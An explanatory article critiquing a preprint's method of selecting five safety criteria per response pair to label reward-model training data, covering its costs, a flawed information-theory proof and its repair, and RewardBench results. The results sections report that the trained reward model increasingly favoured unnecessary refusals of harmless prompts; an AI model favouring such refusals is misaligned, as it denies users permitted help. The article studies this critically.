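To find the five largest gaps, the judge has to rate both responses on all 100 criteria. That takes 200 ratings, including the ten the method keeps, so applying the formula literally saves no ratings. It could still give better labels than an average over the whole pool, but a developer who wants to spend less needs to predict which criteria will have the largest gaps before collecting the ratings.

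Li and colleagues therefore trained a selector, called the Rule Adapter, to predict the five criteria from the prompt and the two responses. They took real user prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, kept those related to safety, and removed near-duplicates, which left about 3,800. They got another 500 by asking a model with its safety training removed for prompts likely to draw out harmful answers. Six models answered each prompt, giving 15 pairs of answers per prompt and about 63,000 pairs in total.

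The judge rated every answer on every criterion in the pool, and the formula picked the five top-scoring criteria for each pair of answers. The selector was then trained to pick those five. Since the scores already include relevance, a trained selector doesn't need a separate similarity calculation.

The team built the selector in two ways, both starting from Llama 3.2-3B, a small open-weight model with about 3 billion parameters.

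**The classifier** replaces the model's usual output with 100 numbers, one for each criterion. Each number is the estimated probability $p_i$ that criterion $i$ belongs to the top five. For one pair, with $y_i = 1$ for the five correct criteria and $y_i = 0$ for the other 95, training reduces the binary cross-entropy

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{100} \bigl[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\bigr].$$

This penalty grows when the model gives a low probability to a correct criterion or a high one to an incorrect criterion. In use, the selector takes the five criteria with the highest probabilities. The targets don't include the size of a gap, so a criterion that narrowly missed the top five is labeled incorrect, just like one with no gap.

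**The generator** keeps the model's ability to write text. It is given the prompt and both responses and asked for the five safety rules on which the responses differ most. It is trained to write out the correct five rules, word by word. This is more flexible in principle because the output isn't tied to 100 fixed positions, but the model can also write a rule that isn't in the pool.

The preprint's main text describes the Rule Adapter as a classifier. The appendix that sets out the two designs doesn't compare them or report how many of the true top five criteria either one finds. That number would be useful because accuracy is misleading here. A selector that rejected every criterion would classify 95 of the 100 correctly while finding none of the top five. Picking five at random would find an average of 0.25 correct criteria.

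To label a new pair, the selector reads it and names five criteria, Llama3-70B rates both responses on those five, and the response with the higher average wins. The team labelled the 1,000 pairs for its reward model this way, so the benchmark results depend on the criteria the selector predicted would show the largest gaps, which may not be the ones that do. If the selector picks criteria on which the responses barely differ, errors in Llama3-70B's ratings can decide the label, as they can when criteria are drawn at random.

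The budget stays at five criteria however much the responses differ. Li and colleagues mention that the selector could instead return every criterion whose gap exceeds a threshold. A pair with two such gaps would then need four ratings, and a pair with twenty would need forty. They kept the number fixed because varying it would complicate training and make costs hard to predict.

### When the selector pays for itself

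The selector replaces 200 ratings per new pair with ten, a saving of 190, but someone has to pay for its training data first. At 15 pairs per prompt, 63,000 pairs correspond to 4,200 prompts, somewhat below the rounded figure of 5,000 behind the earlier estimate of three million ratings. Six responses to each of 4,200 prompts, rated on 100 criteria, come to 2.52 million. The number of new pairs needed to recover that is

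$$N = \frac{2{,}520{,}000}{2R - 2r} = \frac{2{,}520{,}000}{200 - 10} \approx 13{,}300.$$

With the rounder figure of three million ratings, $N$ is about 15,800. The calculation assumes that the alternative is to rate the whole pool, that every rating takes the same amount of compute, that no response appears in more than one new pair, and that training and running the selector take no compute. The last assumption has almost no effect on the result, because a 3-billion-parameter model uses far less compute to read a pair once than a 70-billion-parameter model uses for a single rating, and training the selector takes little compute compared with millions of such ratings.

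Changing the other assumptions can move the answer a long way.

| Situation | Saving per new pair, in judge ratings | New pairs to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Each response appears in one pair | 190 | 13,300 |
| Six responses per prompt, paired in every way | 30 or slightly more | up to 84,000 |
| People rate the new pairs, at ten times the judge's cost | 1,900 | 1,300 |

In the second row, reusing each response's ratings in five pairs reduces the ratings needed for the whole pool to 600 for 15 pairs, or 40 per pair, compared with at most ten per pair with the selector. The third row is the most favourable to the method. Li and colleagues say they built the selector partly because asking human annotators for 200 scores per pair is impractical. But a selector trained on Llama3-70B's ratings predicts where that model's ratings of two responses will differ, which may not be where people's ratings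 differ.

In the team's main experiment, the selector saved 190,000 ratings on the 1,000 pairs, far fewer than the 2.52 million needed up front. The team also used it to relabel samples from a dataset of human preferences, two samples each of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 pairs. Even if none of those overlapped, the total including the main experiment is 17,000 pairs, only slightly more than needed to break even. This doesn't count against training the selector once and using it long term, which is how the preprint presents the method.

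The trained model can stay in use only if the pool of criteria stays the same. To add one criterion, a developer would have to rate all 25,200 training responses on it, recompute the top five criteria for every pair, and retrain the model. Rewriting twenty criteria after a change in safety policy would require about half a million new ratings.

Two months later, Xiaomin Li, the preprint's first author, and colleagues listed extra training data and heavy computation as drawbacks of choosing criteria dynamically (Li, Chen et al., 2025, *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*). They used GPT-4 to help pick ten criteria from the same pool of 100 and gave each a fixed weight for all prompts, so they didn't need a selector. They still needed about 1.4 million ratings up front to score both responses in about 70,000 pairs on all ten criteria.

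### The maximum discrepancy competition

An older family of methods with almost the same name serves a different purpose. These methods compare two models by finding the inputs on which they disagree most, then having people settle the disagreement.

The original version comes from vision research. Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, compare computer models that predict how people perceive properties such as contrast or image quality. Their method generates a pair of images that one model scores as far apart as possible and the other scores the same. People then look at the pair. If they easily see a difference, the model that gave both images the same score has failed. The experimenters then reverse the models' roles and repeat the procedure. The better model is the one whose extreme pairs people find easier to tell apart. *Quantifying Visual Image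 Quality* (2021) calls the two roles attacker and defender, and explains that one counterexample is enough to refute a model, whereas no practical experiment can cover enough of the possible images to confirm one.

Later versions search a collection of images instead of generating them. In *Group MAD Competition*, Ma and colleagues (2016) built a database of 94,880 distorted images and used it to compare 16 models of image quality. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) changed "differentiation" to "discrepancy" and applied the idea to classifiers, which name the object in a picture. Running two classifiers on a huge set of unlabelled images takes little effort, and people need to examine only the few images on which the classifiers disagree most, however large the set. The size of a disagreement takes some care to define, because a measure that records only whether two labels match treats confusing a chihuahua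 with another breed of dog the same as calling it a watermelon, which is a bigger mistake.

*Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (Feng, Ding et al., 2025) extends the method to chat models. For each pair of models, it selects the prompts on which their responses differ most. People then make a three-way choice about each pair of responses, and the Elo rating system turns these choices into a ranking. The paper compares eight models on knowledge, mathematics, writing and coding, and reports that a small set of prompts reproduced the reference ranking.

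| Method | What it compares | What it selects | Who settles the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Simoncelli | Two models of perception | Pairs of generated images | People |
| *I Am Going MAD* | Two image classifiers | Images from a large collection | People |
| Feng and colleagues | Two language models | Prompts | People |
| Li and colleagues | Two responses to one prompt | Criteria | The judge whose ratings defined the gaps |

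The preprint by Li's team cites none of these papers, and the success of the competitions is poor evidence for its method. If two classifiers label a picture of a single object differently, at least one of them is wrong, and a person can tell which. But two responses can receive different politeness ratings that are both correct, and the difference may have nothing to do with which response is better. The competitions also use people who played no part in measuring the disagreement, whereas in Li and colleagues' method the same judge supplies both the gaps that train the selector and the ratings that decide the label. If that judge consistently misreads a criterion, its error can create a large gap that is then counted as evidence.

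## Whether the largest gaps carry the most information

Li and colleagues support maximum-discrepancy selection with a theorem that the $r$ criteria with the largest absolute gaps are more informative than any other $r$ criteria about which response is truly better. Their proof contains an error, but the conclusion does follow from their premises. The weak point is the premise that a criterion with a larger gap is more likely to favour the better response, since anyone who doubted the method would doubt that premise.

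### Measuring information in bits

*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one uncertain thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two random variables $U$ and $V$ it is

$$I(U;V) = \sum_{u,v} P(u,v)\,\log_2 \frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}.$$

The fraction is how often two values occur together divided by how often they would if the variables were unrelated. When the variables are unrelated, every fraction is 1, so every logarithm and the mutual information are 0. Mutual information is measured in bits. One bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely.

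Let $Y$ be the better of two responses, with A and B equally likely, and let a criterion cast a vote $T$ that is right with probability $p$ whichever response is better. There is one bit of uncertainty before the vote. Afterwards the remaining uncertainty is the binary entropy $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, so the vote is worth

$$I(T;Y) = 1 - h(p).$$

A vote that is right three times in four provides 0.19 bits of information, and one that is right half the time provides none. A vote that is always wrong provides a full bit, because anyone who knows it is always wrong can reverse it.

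### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns a single prompt with two responses, A and B, and assumes that one is truly better. Li and colleagues describe this hidden preference as an ideal that even human preferences only approximate. They also assume that A and B are equally likely to be better. This assumption is harmless, since a developer can add a second copy of every pair with the responses in reverse order.

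Each criterion then votes for A or B. If the gap is $d_i = a_i - b_i$, the vote is right with probability

$$\sigma(d_i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d_i}},$$

which is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The table shows what this implies for gaps of several sizes. The preprint doesn't calculate these values, but they follow from its formulas.

| Gap | Chance that the vote is right | Information in the vote |
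|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.002 bits |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.04 bits |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 bits |

When ratings run from −1 to 1, the largest possible gap is 2, so no criterion in this model is right more than 88% of the time. If the same responses were rated from 0 to 1, the largest gap would be 1, and a criterion with that gap would be right 73% of the time and provide a third as many bits. The number of bits therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, although the order of the criteria does not.

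The last premise is that the votes are independent once the truth is fixed, so if A is better, a wrong vote for B on one criterion doesn't make the same error more likely on the others. The preprint justifies this on the grounds that the team had filtered the pool for criteria whose meanings differed as much as possible. But votes on criteria with different meanings can still be wrong together, because one judge rates them all and may misread a passage that matters to several.

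### The error in the proof

The proof first shows that the information in a single vote grows with the absolute gap. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here the two distributions are how the criterion votes when A is better and how it votes when B is better, and the divergence between them equals the mutual information. This part is correct apart from a minor error, the claim that entropy rises between $p = 0.5$ and $p = 1$, where it falls.

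The next step adds up the votes. Writing $T_S$ for all the votes of the criteria in a set $S$, the preprint claims that

$$I(T_S;Y) = \sum_{i \in S} I(T_i;Y).$$

If that were true, three votes at a gap of 2 would provide $3 \times 0.473 = 1.42$ bits about a question that contains only one bit.

To see what went wrong, write $H$ for entropy and split the mutual information into two parts:

$$I(T_S;Y) = H(T_S) - H(T_S \mid Y).$$

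The votes are independent given the truth, so the second part, their entropy given the truth, is a sum over the votes. The first part, their joint entropy, would be a sum only if the votes were also independent when the truth is unknown. They aren't, because each vote tends to follow the truth. Two votes at a gap of 2, for example, agree 79% of the time. The first vote makes the second partly predictable, so their joint entropy is less than the sum of their separate entropies. The sum in the proof is therefore only an upper bound on the information.

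The correct figure for three votes at a gap of 2 is 0.82 bits. The first vote contributes 0.47, the second 0.21 and the third 0.13.

The set with the highest upper bound doesn't always provide the most information. Suppose two criteria each vote for A half the time when A is better, and always vote for B when B is better. A third always votes for A when A is better, and votes for B 52% of the time when B is better. Each of the first two provides 0.311 bits on its own and the third provides 0.327, so with a budget of two, the upper bound is highest for the third plus one of the others. That pair provides 0.510 bits, while the first two together provide 0.549. All the votes in this example are independent given the truth, so the premise that lets the proof add the individual values doesn't guarantee that the set with the highest sum is the most informative.

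The example works because the criteria's votes are more reliable when one response is better than when the other is. Such cases can't arise in Li and colleagues' model, which assumes that a vote is equally reliable whichever response is better. A different proof can use this assumption.

### A proof that works

A vote's reliability has to be $\sigma(|d_i|)$, not $\sigma(d_i)$ as in the preprint's model, which uses the signed gap. If a criterion rates A at −1 and B at 1, the gap is −2, and the model makes its vote right with probability $\sigma(-2)$, or 12%. Swapping the responses changes the gap to 2 and the probability to 88%. The order of the responses can't make that difference, and the preprint's own reason for treating A and B as equally likely depends on swaps being harmless.

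This correction doesn't change the amounts of information, because a vote that is wrong 88% of the time is as useful as one that is right 88% of the time if you know to reverse it. But it does matter for labelling, because the label goes to the response with the higher average rating, without reversing criteria that are usually wrong.

The repaired proof, which is not in the preprint, uses an idea that the statistician David Blackwell developed in the early 1950s for comparing experiments. One source of evidence is at least as good as another if you can turn the first into the second by adding random noise.

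Take a vote that is right with probability $p$ and a weaker one that is right with probability $q$, where $p > q \geq 0.5$. Reverse the stronger vote at random with probability

$$f = \frac{p-q}{2p-1}.$$

Reversing a vote at random can make it exactly as reliable as a weaker one. If a vote is right with probability $p$ and the weaker vote is right with probability $q$, the chance of reversal $f$ has to satisfy $p(1-f) + (1-p)f = q$. For example, reversing a vote at a gap of 2 about 20% of the time makes it equivalent to a vote at a gap of 1.

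The $r$ criteria with the largest absolute gaps can be compared with any other set of $r$ criteria by sorting each set from largest gap to smallest. Every gap in the first set is at least as large as the gap in the same position in the other set, so each vote in the first set can be weakened by random reversals until it matches its counterpart. Because the votes are independent given the truth, the weakened set behaves exactly like the other set. Random reversals can't add information about which response is better, so the original set carries at least as much information as the other set, which proves the theorem.

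This argument is more general than the original one because it doesn't need the logistic function, only that reliability starts at 50% or higher and rises with the absolute gap. It also shows that the votes from the largest gaps lead to a final decision at least as accurate as one based on any rival set. Someone with those votes could always add noise to make them as unreliable as the rival votes, then decide the same way. This is useful because the theorem is about the whole collection of votes, whereas a reward model learns only from the preference label. Three votes at a gap of 2 contain 0.82 bits, but a label based on them is right 96% of the time and contains 0.76 bits.

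The corrected model even justifies averaging the ratings. A vote's odds of being right are $\sigma(|d_i|)/(1-\sigma(|d_i|)) = e^{|d_i|}$. Odds from independent votes multiply, so if each criterion votes for the response it rated higher,

$$P(\text{A is better} \mid \text{votes}) = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S} d_i\Bigr).$$

The sum of the gaps is positive exactly when A has the higher average, so under these premises the label always goes to the response that is more likely to be better.

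In the abstract of the ICML version, Li and colleagues make the same claim as in the preprint, but write that the strategy "optimizes" the mutual information instead of "maximizes" it. The abstract contains no proof, so these corrections apply to the preprint's version.

### Is a larger gap a more reliable vote?

Everything so far depends on the assumption that a criterion with a larger gap is more likely to identify the better response. Li and colleagues make this assumption without testing it. They cite the Bradley-Terry formula as the basis for their proof, but that formula converts scores for a response's *overall* quality into the probability that people will prefer it. Applying it to ratings on a single criterion treats that criterion as a measure of overall quality. Doing this for all 100 criteria implies that a gap of 1 on politeness is as strong a sign of the better response as a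 gap of 1 on reducing harm.

In the burning pan example, the gap for the friendly closing line would be close to 2 on Li and colleagues' scale. The model therefore assigns that criterion an 88% chance of picking the better response, but the real chance is probably not much above 50%.

One way to express this is to give each criterion its own sensitivity $k_i$, which describes how strongly its gap predicts the overall preference:

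$$P(\text{vote } i \text{ is right}) = \sigma(k_i\,|d_i|).$$

The repaired proof still works, but the best set is the one with the largest values of $k_i|d_i|$. This is the set with the largest gaps only in special cases, such as when every $k_i$ is the same. For example, if the sensitivity $k_i$ were 0.1 for the closing line and 3 for reducing harm, a gap of 2 on the closing line would carry 0.007 bits and a gap of 1 on harm would carry 0.72 bits. Maximum-discrepancy selection would take the closing line first, although it carries about a hundredth of the information.

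The preprint's examples show how confident the premise can make the model. In the Chandler conversation, if all five chosen gaps favour the cheerful response, as the judge's choice of it suggests, they sum to 6.29, and the model is 99.8% certain that the cheerful response is better. If the two smallest gaps, 0.80 and 0.65, favour the sarcastic response instead, the model is still 97% certain. Such certainty is hard to justify when the user may well have wanted the sarcasm. The three largest gaps also all concern politeness in some form, so they are hardly independent evidence.

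In the pet video example, the model converts the apparently spurious gap on privacy, 0.53, into a 63% chance of being right.

The theorem covers only the gaps. Under its premises, adding a relevance term to the selection formula could never increase the information in the chosen set and might reduce it, so the term makes sense only if some large gaps mean less than others. But the term measures similarity to the prompt, which is a poor substitute for sensitivity because it only compares subject matter.

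### Evidence from human preferences

Researchers can measure whether gaps predict preferences, and *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the later project that gave ten criteria fixed weights, comes close to doing so. For each criterion, the team calculated how often the response that people preferred had the higher rating. They also calculated the entropy of each criterion's ratings, which is high when the ratings spread evenly over many values and low when most of them are the same.

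Criteria with higher entropy were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.84 on one dataset, −0.96 on the other and −0.93 on both combined. The team therefore weights each criterion in proportion to $e^{-H/2}$, where $H$ is the entropy of its ratings, so one extra unit of entropy cuts the weight by about 39%.

Maximum-discrepancy selection may tend to choose the kind of criterion that *ENCORE* found to be least accurate, because a criterion whose ratings vary widely is more likely to produce a large gap. If so, sensitivity would be lowest for the criteria with the largest gaps.

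This evidence is indirect, though. Entropy describes a criterion's ratings over the whole dataset, while a gap compares the two responses to one prompt. Ratings can vary greatly from one prompt to the next while the two responses to each prompt score about the same. Entropy also ignores how far apart the ratings are, so ratings split evenly between 0.4 and 0.5 have the same entropy as ratings split evenly between 0 and 1. Finally, each correlation is computed from only ten criteria.

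*ENCORE*'s explanation for the correlation between high rating entropy and low accuracy is less convincing than the correlation itself. *ENCORE* suggests that evenly spread ratings resemble random guessing. But a judge could use every rating equally often and still always rate the better response higher, which would combine maximum entropy with perfect accuracy. The paper's supporting theorem doesn't resolve this problem, because it treats a "maximally entropic" criterion as one that fails to rate correct responses higher, and so assumes the link between entropy and accuracy that it was meant to explain.

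The *ENCORE* correlations suggest that criteria that often have large gaps may not be more accurate than other criteria. It is much more plausible that a given criterion is more accurate on the pairs where its own gap is large, since a small gap may be only judge error. But that is not enough to justify maximum-discrepancy selection, because it compares the gap on one criterion with the gap on another.

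The *ENCORE* dataset already has the data for a direct test, since it includes ratings for both responses in every pair as well as the human choice. For each of the ten criteria, a researcher could sort the pairs by the size of the rating gap and count how often people chose the higher-rated response at each gap size. If that share rose with the gap at the same rate for all ten criteria, the result would support the theorem's premise. If the rates differed, they would provide the missing sensitivities, and a developer could multiply each gap by its criterion's sensitivity before ranking the criteria. Human choices would still be only a stand-in for the theorem's hidden preference, which nobody can observe.

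### Why the theorem can't explain five beating a hundred

The theorem compares sets of the same size. It shows which five criteria to check if you can check only five, but not that five are better than six. In fact, an extra vote never reduces the information:

$$I(T_S, T_j;Y) = I(T_S;Y) + I(T_j;Y \mid T_S) \;\geq\; I(T_S;Y).$$

The last term in the middle expression is the information vote $j$ adds once the other votes are known. It can't be negative, because anyone can ignore a vote that doesn't help. Checking all 100 criteria therefore provides at least as much information as checking any five. This holds for any votes, independent or not.

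Yet in Li and colleagues' experiments, a reward model trained on labels from five selected criteria scored higher than one trained on labels from all 100. Under the theorem's premises, averaging doesn't explain this result, even though an average can't ignore a useless vote as an ideal decision-maker can. The sum of the gaps already gives each vote the right weight, and a vote with a small gap has little influence because it is only slightly better than chance. Adding the other 95 criteria would therefore make the label more accurate or leave its accuracy unchanged.

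The advantage of a short list must therefore come from something the premises exclude, possibly judge error. In the earlier example of one real gap among 99 small errors, the model treats a measured gap of 0.1 as a vote that is right 52% of the time, but these votes are right only 50% of the time. Each one gets slightly too much weight, and together they sometimes outweigh the real gap. Dropping them improves the label, although someone who knew which gaps were errors could do just as well with all 100 ratings.

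Li and colleagues attribute the weaker result for the full pool to redundancy and to bias from superfluous criteria. Redundant criteria violate the theorem's premise that votes are independent, and a biased criterion violates its premise that every vote is right at least half the time. If their explanation is correct, the five selected criteria did better because the premises were false for the other 95, but the theorem does not guarantee that they were true for the five.

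## How maximum-discrepancy selection did in tests

Li's group tested the method by training a reward model on labels from the selected criteria and scoring it on a public safety benchmark. Accuracy rose from 92.7% to 95.1%, higher than with labels from random criteria or from the whole pool. But almost all of the gain came from one type of prompt, and the model got just nine more of the 740 test items right than the one trained on the whole pool.

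### The main experiment

Li and colleagues started with an open 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork that had already been trained on preference labels. They trained it further on the 1,000 pairs labelled with the selector's help, going through the data twice, and named the result RAMO.

The test was the safety part of RewardBench. Each item has a prompt and two responses, one marked as better, and the reward model is right if it gives that response the higher score. In 490 of the 740 items, the user asks for something a model should refuse, and the better response is a refusal or another harmless reply. In the other 250, the prompt only sounds dangerous, like a question about killing a computer process, and the better response answers it. *RewardBench* (2024) includes both kinds so that a reward model can't do well just by favouring refusals.

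For comparison, the team trained other versions on labels it produced in different ways. The table gives each version's accuracy in percent. Do Not Answer is a subset of 136 requests that should be refused.

| Source of the labels | Do Not Answer | Harmless prompts | All 740 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training (starting model) | 77.2 | 96.4 | 92.7 |
| Five criteria from the selector (RAMO) | 91.2 | 93.2 | 95.1 |
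| All 100 criteria | 81.6 | 95.6 | 93.9 |
| GPT-4 picks the better response directly | 79.4 | 96.0 | 93.4 |
| Five random criteria, redrawn for each pair | 79.9 | 95.4 | 93.3 |
| Five random criteria, the same for every pair | 77.2 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
| Five criteria chosen by GPT-4 for each pair | 75.7 | 96.4 | 92.8 |

The scores for the two random versions are averages over three trials. On the three subsets that the table leaves out, every version scored between 94% and 100%.

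RAMO beat the version trained on all 100 criteria while using a twentieth as many ratings per pair, not counting those needed to train the selector. More surprisingly, GPT-4's choices (last row) improved the starting model by only 0.1 points, even though GPT-4 could read both responses. This may be because the team asked it for the most critical criteria, not those on which the responses differed.

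### Where the gain came from

RAMO got 704 items right and the starting model got 686. RAMO gained 19 items on Do Not Answer and 7 on the other requests that should be refused, but lost 8 on the harmless prompts. On the 604 items outside Do Not Answer, RAMO got 580 right, one fewer than the starting model.

The starting model made 31 of its 54 errors on Do Not Answer, where it had the most room to improve, so the concentration of the gain isn't suspicious in itself. The loss on harmless prompts is more worrying, because errors there nearly doubled, from 9 to 17.

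Longer training made this loss worse. Li and colleagues report that accuracy on harmless prompts fell from 94.0% after one pass through the data to 93.2% after two, 91.6% after three and 90.0% after four. Two other starting models they tried improved overall, by 1.8 and 0.9 points, but got worse on harmless prompts, by 3.2 and 4.2 points. The simplest explanation is that training on these labels makes the reward model favour refusals in general, including unnecessary ones. The fact that all the criteria in the pool were written with safety in mind can't be the whole reason, because training on labels from all 100 criteria lowered accuracy on harmless prompts by only 0.8 points.

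RewardBench also has sections unrelated to safety. RAMO fell from 96.6% to 92.2% on ordinary chat and from 95.5% to 93.5% on reasoning, but rose from 87.9% to 89.0% on harder chat. A version trained for one pass over 2,000 pairs had the same safety score as RAMO but only 81.6% on ordinary chat, so checking the safety score alone can miss large drops in other sections.

### How many criteria, and how much relevance

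The team also varied the number of criteria per pair. Each score is an average over two trained models.

| Criteria per pair | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 93.6 | 93.9 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 93.6 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 93.9 |

Scores peak at five criteria, and Li and colleagues conclude that both too few and too many criteria give worse results. If that explained the peak, three and ten criteria should do better than a hundred, but all three settings score 93.9. Apart from the peak, the scores are within 0.6 points of one another and show no trend. The first column might be more useful to a developer on a very small budget, since one selected criterion, at two ratings per pair, did about as well as five random ones at ten ratings per pair.

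The second set of trials varied $\gamma$, the weight on relevance in the selection formula.

| Relevance weight $\gamma$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 93.4 | 94.2 | 93.9 | 94.9 | 92.6 |

At $\gamma = 0.1$ the relevance term is tiny, so the method chooses almost purely by gap. This version, the closest to the theorem, scored 93.4, about the same as random criteria (93.3) and below the whole pool (93.9). At $\gamma = 10$, where relevance dominates, the reward model ended up slightly worse than it started. One particular mixture of gap and relevance did well, but the experiments don't support choosing by gap alone.

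Prediction errors may explain the gap. The selector has to predict the top criteria from the text, and it is probably easier to predict which criteria match a prompt's topic than where a judge's ratings will differ, so the selector may have made more mistakes at $\gamma = 0.1$. The team could have settled this by labelling the pairs with the criteria whose ratings actually differed most, but reports no such test.

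The peaks at five criteria and at $\gamma = 2$ have identical scores on all five subsets, so they almost certainly come from the same two trained models and are not separate evidence.

### How much could be luck

RAMO's 95.1 appears to come from a single training run, since the average of two runs at the same settings was 94.9. Li and colleagues say that RewardBench scores vary very little between trials, which may be true of scoring the same finished model twice, but training a new model adds more variation. In their relabelling experiment, described below, the standard deviation between two runs with different random samples of the data ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 points.

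The results also depend on the choice of test items. RAMO beat the version trained on all 100 criteria by 16 items on some subsets and lost to it by 7 on others. If those 23 items were the only ones on which the two models disagreed, equally good models would still produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time. They probably disagreed on more items, which makes the evidence weaker. The evidence for RAMO's lead over the starting model is stronger, with at least 26 items gained against 8 lost.

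The team also seems to have chosen RAMO's settings by their scores on the test. Its tables cover 18 combinations of criteria count, relevance weight, training length, amount of data and starting model, all scored on the same 740 items. The team doesn't describe a separate set of items for tuning, or a similar search over settings for the versions it compared with RAMO.

By a rough calculation, luck could explain around half of the winning combination's lead. If the 12 combinations in the two tables above were all equally good and a single run varied by half a point, an average over two runs would vary by about 0.35 points. The best of the 12 would then beat the average of the others by about 0.6 through luck alone. The actual lead was 1.2, and it would probably be smaller on a fresh set of test items.

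### Relabelling human preferences

Li and colleagues also applied the method to HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices between pairs of responses. They replaced the human labels with labels from the selector and Llama3-70B, and trained one reward model on each version. The scores are averages over two random samples of the data.

| Pairs | New labels: all items | Human labels: all items | New labels: harmless prompts | Human labels: harmless prompts |
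|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93.6 | 92.4 | 91.6 | 95.8 |
| 2,000 | 93.5 | 92.5 | 90.4 | 95.4 |
| 5,000 | 93.7 | 91.2 | 89.6 | 94.0 |

The new labels did better overall than the human labels at every size, and by 2.5 points at 5,000 pairs. This is the largest lead in any of the team's comparisons of labels, and it comes from data the team didn't generate. But training on the new labels improved the starting model by only about one point. Training on the human labels made that model worse, which accounts for the rest of the lead. At 5,000 pairs, the reward model trained on the new labels also got about 11 more of the 250 harmless prompts wrong than the one trained on human labels, a larger gap than in the main experiment.

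The team suggests that its labels could be better than human labels. The experiment only weakly supports this, because it measures agreement with RewardBench, which reflects particular judgments about when a model should refuse. HH-RLHF also records choices about helpfulness, which count for little on a safety benchmark. The team also didn't relabel the data with random criteria or with the whole pool, so the improvement may come from having Llama3-70B rate responses on any safety criteria, rather than from how the criteria were chosen.

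### From the reward model to a chat model

To see whether RAMO helps to train better chat models, Li and colleagues used it as the reward model in reinforcement learning on 12,000 prompts from HH-RLHF. They trained two small chat models from Meta's Llama 3.2 family and tested them on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about topics such as illegal activities, mental health and privacy. The 1-billion-parameter model's score rose from 54.2 to 56.8, and the 3-billion-parameter model's rose from 76.7 to 77.4.

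The tests don't show that the choice of criteria caused these gains, because the team didn't train the same chat models with the original Skywork reward model or any of the comparison versions. Also, multiple-choice questions test whether a model recognises a safe answer, not how it replies to a dangerous request.

### What the team did not measure

The team doesn't report how accurate the selector is. It could have measured this without buying new ratings, by holding back some of the pairs it had already rated on the whole pool. Without that figure, it is unclear whether a better selector would improve the results or whether this one is already close to the formula's limit.

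The team also didn't report how often its labels agreed with labels from all 100 criteria on the same pairs, or with the human labels in HH-RLHF. Either comparison would have been a more direct test than training a reward model and looking at its benchmark score.

The most important omission for safety is that nobody counted the missed harms in the 1,000 labelled pairs. If one response contains a harm that none of the five chosen criteria covers, the label can favour that response. The benchmark score can't reveal these cases, because a reward model that starts at 92.7% already detects most harms, and a few bad labels could have no visible effect on its score.

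### The leaderboard, then and now

Li and colleagues reported that RAMO had the highest safety score on the RewardBench leaderboard on 25 January 2025, ahead of more than 160 other models. They made the same claim for 25 May in the abstract of the conference version. The ranking was an achievement for a model with 8 billion parameters, but it isn't strong evidence for selecting criteria by gap. The starting model was already within 0.1 points of the best competitor in the team's table, a model with 70 billion parameters, and even the version trained on random criteria would have beaten every competitor listed.

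Researchers had doubts about RewardBench before RAMO reached the top. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the best reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse results after reinforcement learning. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced a successor, *RewardBench 2*, with mostly unpublished prompts and four responses per item instead of two. Existing models scored about 20 points lower on it. The team also found signs that developers had fitted their models to the first version.

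The new benchmark is not much harder on safety, where 17 of the 21 leading models in Malik and colleagues' table score above 90%. RAMO is not among the 21, and the best safety score, 96.9%, is from another Skywork model. The team describes each safety item as having one correct response, which declines the request, and three that comply. If so, the benchmark has no items like the 250 harmless prompts on which RAMO did worse, and a reward model that always favours refusals would do well on its safety section.

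Malik and colleagues also found that, across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results when the reward model picks the best of 16 finished responses. The scores predicted much less about reinforcement learning results. Reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good chat models, as long as they shared the chat model's origins and had trained on similar prompts. A lead of one or two points, like RAMO's over the comparison versions, may therefore make no difference to the resulting chat model.

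RewardBench hasn't disappeared. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), published in June, still reports results on both versions.

No outside team appears to have replicated the RAMO experiments or compared maximum-discrepancy selection with other ways of choosing criteria. The closest follow-up is *ENCORE*, by some of the same researchers, which used a Skywork starting model and the same benchmark but didn't rerun the earlier method. *ENCORE* scored 88.5 overall, with 91.9 on Do Not Answer and only 72.4 on harmless prompts. It used different training data and a different kind of reward model, so its lower score doesn't show that its weighting is worse than RAMO's selection.

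In a side experiment, *ENCORE* averaged only the five criteria whose ratings had the lowest entropy. This did better than random selection, though not as well as weighting all ten criteria. A fixed list of five uses the same ten ratings per pair as maximum-discrepancy selection and needs no selector, so it is an obvious alternative to test against RAMO on the same pairs.

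## Choosing criteria that do not repeat each other

The five criteria with the largest gaps can be a poor choice if several of them measure the same thing. In the Chandler example from Li and colleagues, the user asked for a sarcastic character. The three largest gaps (1.76, 1.61 and 1.47) all concern politeness, and a sarcastic greeting does badly on all three for the same reason. Together they make up 77% of the sum of the five gaps, so most of the measured difference comes from one property of the replies.

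### What a similar criterion adds

The criteria with the largest gaps form the best set in the previous section's model, where votes are independent once the truth is fixed. Votes on similar criteria are not independent in this way. Suppose the vote on judgemental language is only a noisier copy of the vote on rudeness. In the same model, it provides 0.35 bits on its own, but nothing to someone who already knows the rudeness vote. The vote on fostering a sense of community, which has the fourth-largest gap (0.80), provides only 0.11 bits on its own. But if it is independent of the rudeness vote once the truth is fixed, it adds 0.05 bits to what the rudeness vote provides. The best pair is then the first and fourth criteria rather than the first and second.

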